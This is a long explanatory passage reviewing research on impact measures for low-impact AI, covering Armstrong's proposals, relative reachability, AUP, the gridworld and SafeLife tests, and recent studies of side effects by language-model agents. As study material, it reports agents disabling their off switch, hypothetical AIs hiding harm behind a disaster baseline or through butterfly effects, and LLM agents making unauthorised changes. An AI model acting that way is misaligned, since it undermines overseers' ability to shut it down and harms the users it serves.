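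The design doesn't depend on deceiving Alice, though other readers expected an intelligent AI to see through the trick. She can be almost certain that Bob is on and still choose as though he were off, because only the worlds without him affect her score. One reader asked why the designers needed two coordinates if they could make an AI act on a false assumption. Armstrong answered that "deflect the meteor without undue impact" is hard to define, while reduced impact seems easier and a false belief much easier. Combining the two easier parts might achieve the goal without anyone having to define it.

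A more serious objection is that Alice cares only about worlds where the asteroid hits the Earth, so she has little reason to avoid harm that would come after the impact. A reader imagined an AI that runs a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and sells only to people who won't want their money back before the asteroid arrives. In reality the laser works, the Earth survives and the victims lose their savings. As with the car on the winding road, the baseline includes a disaster that hides the harm the agent causes.

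The arrangement also works only if the two AIs can't observe each other. If they were mobile robots, Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while watching him work. She would need increasingly complicated explanations for what she saw, and Armstrong and Levinstein thought her behaviour would probably become undefined.

Alice might also build a machine that gives the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something terrible if he is on. Her penalty covers only the first case. To prevent this, Armstrong considered adding a third term to her utility, which would depend on whether a hypothetical superintelligence could work out from her output that Bob's being on or off mattered to that output. If the machine's program contains no trace of that distinction, it probably behaves the same way in both cases. He thought the idea had potential but still had flaws.

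Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's announcement of the paper, questioned whether the asteroid case needed low-impact methods. If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe system that only answers mathematical questions. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, asking for the "correct x-coordinate" may be dangerous, because the AI could exploit an unintended way of influencing the world. Another reader thought the asteroid was only meant to illustrate how two AIs might divide a task. That is a fair defence of the example, but Kosoy's concern about unintended influence applies to any task where people judge an answer by its effects.

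### Extending the idea of low impact

The last method was meant to let such AIs act in the world and see each other. Alice would first work out general rules for having a low impact when Bob is off, such as "don't take over the world" or "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". She would then write a program for another agent that follows those rules whether or not Bob is on.

The new agent might wrongly learn that low impact requires never completing the laser's coordinates. Armstrong and Levinstein thought they could prevent this by requiring rules that don't depend much on which AIs are running, or by treating a successful deflection as given, as with the stock announcement.

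Armstrong and Levinstein had no solution to the other difficulty. Consider the rule "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts". It predicts no impact while Bob is off, so it is consistent with everything Alice has established. A designer would like to exclude the rule because it seems artificial, but a general test for artificial rules is hard to find.

This is a version of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called something *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally well. "Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

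In *The president didn't die*, Armstrong described six failed attempts to extend good behaviour in this way. He imagined an AI that behaves "nicely" if the US president dies on 1 April, and asked how to make it also behave nicely if the president lives. The vice president in this scenario would start a nuclear war if he took office. If the president dies, the rules "launch a coup if the vice president takes over" and "launch a coup on 2 April" both lead to a coup, but if the president lives, only the second does.

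Hiding the president's fate from the AI doesn't help, because the AI can use news reports instead. Making it believe the president has died, whatever happens, is worse. Like the juror in Armstrong's other example, it has to assume a conspiracy, and it may eventually decide that the laws of physics are wrong. Behaviour that might be good in the world it believes in may not be good in the real one.

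Daniel Dewey suggested letting the AI form accurate beliefs, then changing the one fact just before each decision. Armstrong replied that this small change could imply a completely different world. If the death makes nuclear war certain, the AI would walk through an intact Paris and act as though it were in a crater. If it saw an army barracks, it might start digging for the remains.

He next tried a Bayes net, a diagram of how some facts depend on others. The AI would base its decisions only on facts such as "there is a nuclear war", and never directly on the president's fate. But it would still be allowed to build a second AI that checks whether the president is alive and acts accordingly. Restricting the AI's values instead of its decisions does not solve the grue problem, since one of the facts could be "war if the president died, peace if he lived".

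In a follow-up post, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong said the problem had turned out much harder than expected, but he kept working on it. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of an AI that can recognise hot dogs and then sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argue that AI alignment requires the ability to extend a concept or goal safely beyond the setting that defined it.

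### Exempting an effect or paying for it

Relative reachability and AUP don't exempt the intended effect from their penalties, so the agent does the task only if the reward outweighs the penalty. Designers don't need a random message source or a second AI, but they have to set a larger reward for a larger intended effect.

A large reward weakens the penalty on side effects. Suppose a task requires changes with a penalty of 100, so the designers set the reward at 200. The agent finds an action that raises its chance of success by five percentage points but has a side effect with a penalty of 5. The action adds 10 points of expected reward, so the agent takes it. If the designers could exempt the required changes from the penalty, a reward of 20 would be enough to motivate the agent. The same action would then add only 1 point of expected reward, and the agent would reject it because of the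 penalty of 5.

On this point the 2017 approach is better, since it can permit a large benefit without weakening the penalty on harm elsewhere. But each exemption leaves some effects unpenalized, and a powerful AI could do a great deal of damage through one message. The later methods at least apply the penalty to everything the agent does.

### Value-free, safe and useful

By March 2019 Armstrong had become doubtful about every purely formal definition of low impact, "including my own attempts". In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Most people would call the AI low-impact if the fourth output turns on the light and high-impact if it starts the war. But a utility function could rate a yellow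 light in that room as the worst thing imaginable, and under that function the war would be the low-impact choice.

The second of the 2017 rules has this weakness because it takes the largest change for any utility function in a set. To keep the yellow-light function out, someone has to decide which functions are reasonable. Armstrong made the same complaint about penalties on irreversible changes. Every change is irreversible at the level of physics, so a penalty that protects vases but ignores the convection currents in the room already reflects what people care about.

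He still thought this was easier than giving an AI a complete set of human values. People who disagree deeply about morality can agree that a low-impact robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly but can ignore convection currents.

A commenter thought Armstrong was asking for too much certainty. An AI that divides the world into sensible categories would probably never treat a yellow light as a catastrophe, so informal reasoning might justify reasonable confidence, though not confidence that the chance of failure is only one in a billion. Armstrong replied that his counterexamples were formal because the proposals usually were. Turner objected that the argument rested on confusing a huge change in utility with a huge change in *attainable* utility. In AUP, one strange auxiliary goal among thirty has little influence, while a war that disabled the agent would affect all thirty. Turner's reply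 addresses the example, but designers still have to choose goals that mostly concern things people care about.

Rohin Shah described the general difficulty as a conflict between three aims. An impact measure should be objective, so that it doesn't depend on human values; it should be safe, so that it prevents every catastrophe; and it should leave the AI able to do useful things. He thought most proposals pursued the first two aims and barely addressed the third, and he expected a strong trade-off between them. An objective measure can't distinguish moving air from moving people, so if designers set the penalty's weight high enough to stop every catastrophe, they are likely to stop useful work too.

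Turner's 2019 discussion, which quotes Shah's view and several others, began with a remark by Oliver Habryka. Habryka had recommended a grant for Turner's work but thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment. One participant thought that any computer that does something important changes the future through chaotic effects, so a useful measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge what matters. With that description, he thought, designers could teach the AI human values directly and would not need an impact measure. The participant called this view an impression more than a belief.

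Another participant thought AUP avoided part of the problem by aiming only to prevent catastrophes. But an AI that relied on AUP might still cause lesser harms, so people couldn't safely use it to invent a better widget or help someone's career. They would have to reserve it for work such as reducing the risk of human extinction, where those harms might be worth accepting.

Paul Christiano, whom Turner also quoted, doubted that low impact was the right aim. He expected AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people no longer understood what was happening or how to steer it. They would then want AI to help them negotiate, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which would have a large impact. He could not see any objective sense in which the terrible outcomes would have more impact than the good ones. He thought a low-impact AI would suit a world that had agreed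 not to transform itself and feared doing so by accident, but he considered such a world unlikely.

Krakovna shared several of these worries. Her greatest concern was that things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules, would dominate the penalty in the real world. An agent that can't perceive molecules would ignore them, but it might then also miss a poisonous gas. She also saw a problem with counting only predictable effects, as people do when they assign responsibility. The agent might deliberately cause harm through butterfly effects, because the penalty wouldn't cover them. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would help but make it somewhat less useful.

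But Krakovna thought a measure could draw on human values as long as it was easier to design than a complete account of them, and she thought one method already met that condition. Shah and colleagues had shown that an agent can learn some human preferences from the state in which it starts. For example, if a vase is still whole in a room people use every day, they have probably taken care not to break it. Designers could also choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people value and rely on the agent to generalise.

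This is a good answer to the demand for objectivity, but it means giving up Yudkowsky's hope of defining low impact without a theory of human values. One participant thought the research was useful for that reason. He had learned from relative reachability how much a measure depends on how its designers describe the world, and he suggested training an AI to judge how different two situations are instead of which is better.

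Turner later agreed with much of the pessimism about using impact measures in practice, but not with pessimism about the value of studying them. He thought the ideal was fairly clear but that there might be no clean way to implement it. Krakovna expected a steep trade-off between safety and capability if the measures couldn't separate what people consider high and low impact. She thought researchers could learn most about this by moving from gridworlds to harder environments, such as Atari games.

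## What the tests found, from gridworlds to larger systems

DeepMind's group and Turner's group both tested impact penalties in gridworlds, and in 2020 Turner's group also tested them in a much larger simulation. None of these studies tested the four measures Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017, so the results mostly concern penalties based on what an agent is able to do.

### DeepMind's comparison

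In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, which AUP uses). They also varied the discounting and whether the measure counted only losses or both losses and gains. This gave 24 penalties.

Each agent trained with tabular Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. It acted at random at first, then less and less often, and in the last 1,000 episodes it always took the action it rated highest. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

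They judged the agents by a performance score, hidden from the agents, that reflected both task success and safety. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the fault that the environment is meant to expose. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of the penalty weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the highest score.

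| Task | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: reach the goal without taking the dish | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility score 0; unreachability does not cause interference | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase: take the vase off the belt and leave it safe | 0.98 | All do well | Most versions put the vase back | All do well |
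| Box: reach the goal without pushing the box into a corner | 0 | Unreachability scores 0; the others are near 1 | Same | Same |

The agent without a penalty already did well on two of the three tasks. In the sushi environment, it could reach the goal in the same number of steps with or without taking the dish, so it usually left the dish alone. In the vase environment, it had no reason to put the vase back. These two tasks mainly test whether a penalty creates a new fault. A penalty corrects an existing fault only in the box task, where the shortest route pushes the box into the corner.

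The search over weights also makes failures more informative than successes, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights prevented the fault, while a score near 1 means only that at least one did.

With the inaction baseline, only the undiscounted measures that ignored gains reliably kept the agent from putting the vase back. Discounted attainable utility sometimes did so when it counted only losses. This surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who suspected that the agent's estimates had not converged.

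Across the three tasks, relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability did equally well with the inaction baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues also tested an environment, borrowed from Turner's group, in which the agent can disable its off switch. With the starting-state baseline, the agent did not disable the switch under any of the penalties. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they counted gains too. The researchers had no results for the stepwise baseline because their method of calculating rollouts required the environment to be deterministic, which this one was not.

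The off-switch result also depends on how the simulation represents a shutdown. In this environment, a shutdown ends the episode. Krakovna and colleagues note that the result does not hold in a similar environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the interrupted agent gets stuck instead.

### Changing AUP one part at a time

Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a method at a time to see what each part contributes. They compared full AUP with four variants of it, with relative reachability, and with an ordinary Q-learning agent. Full AUP passed all five tasks.

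| Task | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary Q-learning |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | Ordinary Q-learning |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Ordinary Q-learning, relative reachability, model-free AUP, starting-state AUP, decrease-only AUP |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability, inaction AUP |
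| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Starting-state AUP |

The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. A hidden score subtracted 2 points for the side effect, so an agent that completed the task but caused the side effect scored −1, worse than the 0 for doing nothing. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps.

By default, the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight λ of 0.67. It spent 6,000 episodes learning how well it could pursue those goals, acting at random for the first 4,000. Model-free AUP used only these learned values and compared actions one step ahead. Full AUP and the other variants also had a perfect model of the environment, which let them plan nine steps ahead.

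In the Options task, five random goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues argued that if an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of random goals to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". They took the small number as evidence that these abilities tend to rise and fall together.

The discount factor also needed tuning. At low values, the agent received a large penalty just for moving, because its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. The best value for Options was about 0.996. Closer to 1, performance fell because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

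Relative reachability failed Offset and Correction, and two AUP variants show why. Inaction AUP, which uses the same baseline, also failed Offset, and decrease-only AUP, which also counts only losses, failed Correction. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five tasks if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. They did not test this version, but DeepMind's results partly support them: relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well on all three of DeepMind's main tasks. The two studies provide more evidence about the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains than about whether designers should measure reachable states or attainable goals.

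With the starting state as the baseline, DeepMind's agents left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' AUP agent disabled it. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and found that starting-state AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. DeepMind's search allowed much larger weights.

A larger penalty weight does not necessarily make the agent more useful. In this environment, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is for it to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. An agent would therefore pass even if a heavy penalty had stopped it from doing anything.

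### What the gridworlds leave out

The DeepMind study searched for weights using a score that designers would not have outside a simulation. If designers could write down a score that captured everything they wanted, including safety, they could use it as the reward and would not need an impact penalty. Turner and colleagues kept one default weight for their AUP comparison, but they also examined many settings in environments where they already knew which side effect to look for.

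Both studies also relied on perfect simulation. DeepMind's agents learned from experience which states they could reach, but they used a perfect model to predict what would happen if they did nothing. In Turner's study, the only AUP agent without such a model was among those that disabled the off switch. A real robot would have to predict the consequences of inaction from incomplete knowledge, and any mistakes would carry over into its penalty.

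The environments had only dozens of states, and each contained one known side effect that usually occurred right after the action that caused it. This made it easy to tell which part of a penalty caused which fault. But researchers had built the tasks around faults they already understood, so success at them was weak evidence that a penalty was free of faults nobody had thought of. The self-restricting robot and the open front door, for example, came up later, and neither study tested anything like them.

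Krakovna and colleagues called their environments simplistic and did not claim to have solved the side-effects problem. They considered avoiding the known faults the "bare minimum" for an agent to be both safe and useful.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has, and simple starting patterns can develop in complicated and chaotic ways. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and whose tasks involve creating or removing certain cells. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments this large and changeable.

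Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states, randomly generated levels and many possible side effects in each level. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. At each step it can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. It can also disturb a pattern just by moving next to it, because no cell next to the agent can come to life or die.

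The side effects in this study were changes to green cells, which the task reward ignored. At the end of each episode, the researchers compared the green cells with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

AUP could not use the same random goals as before, because a goal that gave every possible view of SafeLife its own random reward would take far too much experience to learn. Instead, the agent spent 100,000 steps acting at random, and the researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data, to reduce each view to a single number. Nobody chose what that number should represent, and it became the reward for the only auxiliary goal.

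The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal and 3.9 million learning the actual task with the AUP penalty. One comparison agent was trained without a penalty, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Another received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table compares AUP and the simple penalty with PPO.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Simple starting-state penalty |
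|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | Slightly higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About the same as PPO | About 75% of PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower than PPO | 63% of PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

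AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. Turner and colleagues tuned its settings only on the first task, where the reduction was largest. AUP caused 28% as many side effects as PPO in the first experiment on that task, but just over half as many in a second. They also found that its performance depended on which levels the generator happened to produce.

The simple penalty did better than AUP at protecting green cells in some of the first three tasks. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent changes it, so distance from the starting state is a good guide to the damage the agent has done. In the fourth task, new cells keep appearing, and the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically. This fits the earlier objections to the starting-state baseline, but the experiment can't show that the baseline was responsible, because the simple penalty also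 measured deviation differently from AUP.

AUP earned more reward than PPO in two of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had suggested that avoiding side effects must reduce performance at the main task. Turner and colleagues replied that this trade-off might hold for an agent that acts perfectly, but need not hold for one still learning. They suspected that the penalty had accidentally guided the agent towards useful behaviour, which would be surprising because the penalty was based on a goal unrelated to the task.

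### One goal, a rising weight

Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues thought one goal might be enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve. This doesn't explain why using more goals made the results worse, and they left that question open. Until someone answers it, designers can't assume that more goals give better protection.

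The penalty weight, λ, again had a narrow useful range. At a final λ of 0.5 the agent was more cautious than at the default of 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving. The researchers also had to raise λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. If the penalty was too high too soon, the agent learned to do nothing before it could find a safer way to do the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the reverse procedure, in which designers start with a very large weight and lower it until the AI acts. Raising the weight lets the agent learn the task first, but with almost no protection against side effects while it learns. That is acceptable in a simulation, but on a factory floor the agent might break the equipment before the penalty became large enough to prevent it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AUP can still make expensive mistakes during training.

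Most tests used the same eight levels that the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with more training levels, but AUP caused fewer than PPO at every number of levels tested. Some settings also showed promise when every episode took place on a new level, but these needed an autoencoder that produced 16 numbers instead of one.

The SafeLife version of AUP compared each action with the no-op only one step ahead, as had the model-free agent that disabled its off switch in the gridworld. The study shows that AUP can protect green cells in a large environment, but none of the four SafeLife tasks involved an off switch, so it doesn't show that the larger version would let people shut it down.

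### The cost of computing a penalty

A training run with AUP took eight GPU-hours, compared with six for PPO and 16 for a deep Q-network, another standard algorithm. (A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor.) The penalty added about a third to PPO's computing time, mainly because of the preparation it required. With this method, each additional auxiliary goal would need its own million steps of training. Turner and colleagues hoped future versions could learn the auxiliary goals and the main task at the same time.

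They did not test relative reachability in SafeLife, where the exact measure would need a billion billion comparisons for every billion states.

Turner and colleagues also warned developers against relying blindly on any side-effect penalty, however well tested.

### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) judged that impact measures were still limited to "relatively simple environments such as grid worlds". His main reason was that they require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which is impossible in a complex and open-ended setting. He proposed that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement, since an agent's actions are easier to record than their effects. The SafeLife study, five years earlier, is a partial exception because its environment is large, though still a grid.

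New work on the original methods is also still small in scale. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used an AUP-style penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline in a seven-by-five grid. The agent had to reach a goal and could smash large water vats on the way. In some versions, a person was trapped inside a vat.

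When an empty vat stood in the way, the penalty raised the share of vats that survived from 4% to over 99%. But when the vat held a person, the penalty reduced the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. Without the penalty, the agent had rescued people only because smashing the vat was the quickest way to its goal. Tong and colleagues brought the rescue rate back to 99.8% by adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation. The results illustrate that penalties based only on an agent's own abilities give it no reason to help anyone else. Tong and colleagues considered even their own environment too simple.

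In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati tested a penalty related to AUP on language-model agents. They had smaller models score proposed software fixes, and penalised a fix if its scores differed from those of a minimal alternative. With a target of 5%, 5.0% of the chosen fixes contained a planted weakness, compared with 55% without the penalty. The share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, only slightly above the 12.0% from always choosing the minimal fix. The penalty has the same form as AUP but measures the smaller models' opinions, so the result is only weak evidence about whether attainable utility itself would work for such agents.

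Most of the other recent work on language-model agents measures side effects without using an impact penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

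In one task, the user asks the agent to forward an email from Alice, but two of her messages have the same subject line. The models were told to ask for clarification in ambiguous tasks like this, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. An impact penalty would probably not help much here, because forwarding the wrong message changes about as much as forwarding the right one and is a side effect only because the user didn't intend it.

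A list of authorised changes handles this case easily, but someone has to write one for every task, which is the work impact penalties were supposed to avoid. All unauthorised changes also count the same under such a list, whether they are an unwanted comment that a colleague can delete or a confidential email that nobody can retract. *Task Success Is Not Enough* separately reports which changes were visible outside the organisation, but does not estimate how much harm they did.

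The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, instructing the agent to ask for confirmation. In three models, this reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals achieved fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. As with an impact penalty, some of the reduction in damage came from the agent doing less.

Coding agents show a larger gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), frontier agents completed more than 95% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm. Because the tasks were curated, these figures don't measure how often agents cause such harm in everyday use, but they do show that side effects remain a problem beyond the simple agents on which researchers first studied them.

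Some newer safeguards still address irreversibility but don't use a penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a system that blocks a language-model agent's actions if they would be hard to reverse. POLAR is closer to the hard constraints that Krakovna and colleagues found too inflexible, but it is easier to apply than relative reachability because it evaluates one action at a time.

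The original proposals now serve mainly as background. The examples of side-effect research in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) all date from 2017 to 2020. None of the studies described here reports that an AI developer uses relative reachability, AUP or the 2017 penalty in a deployed product, though developers may use related methods without publishing them.
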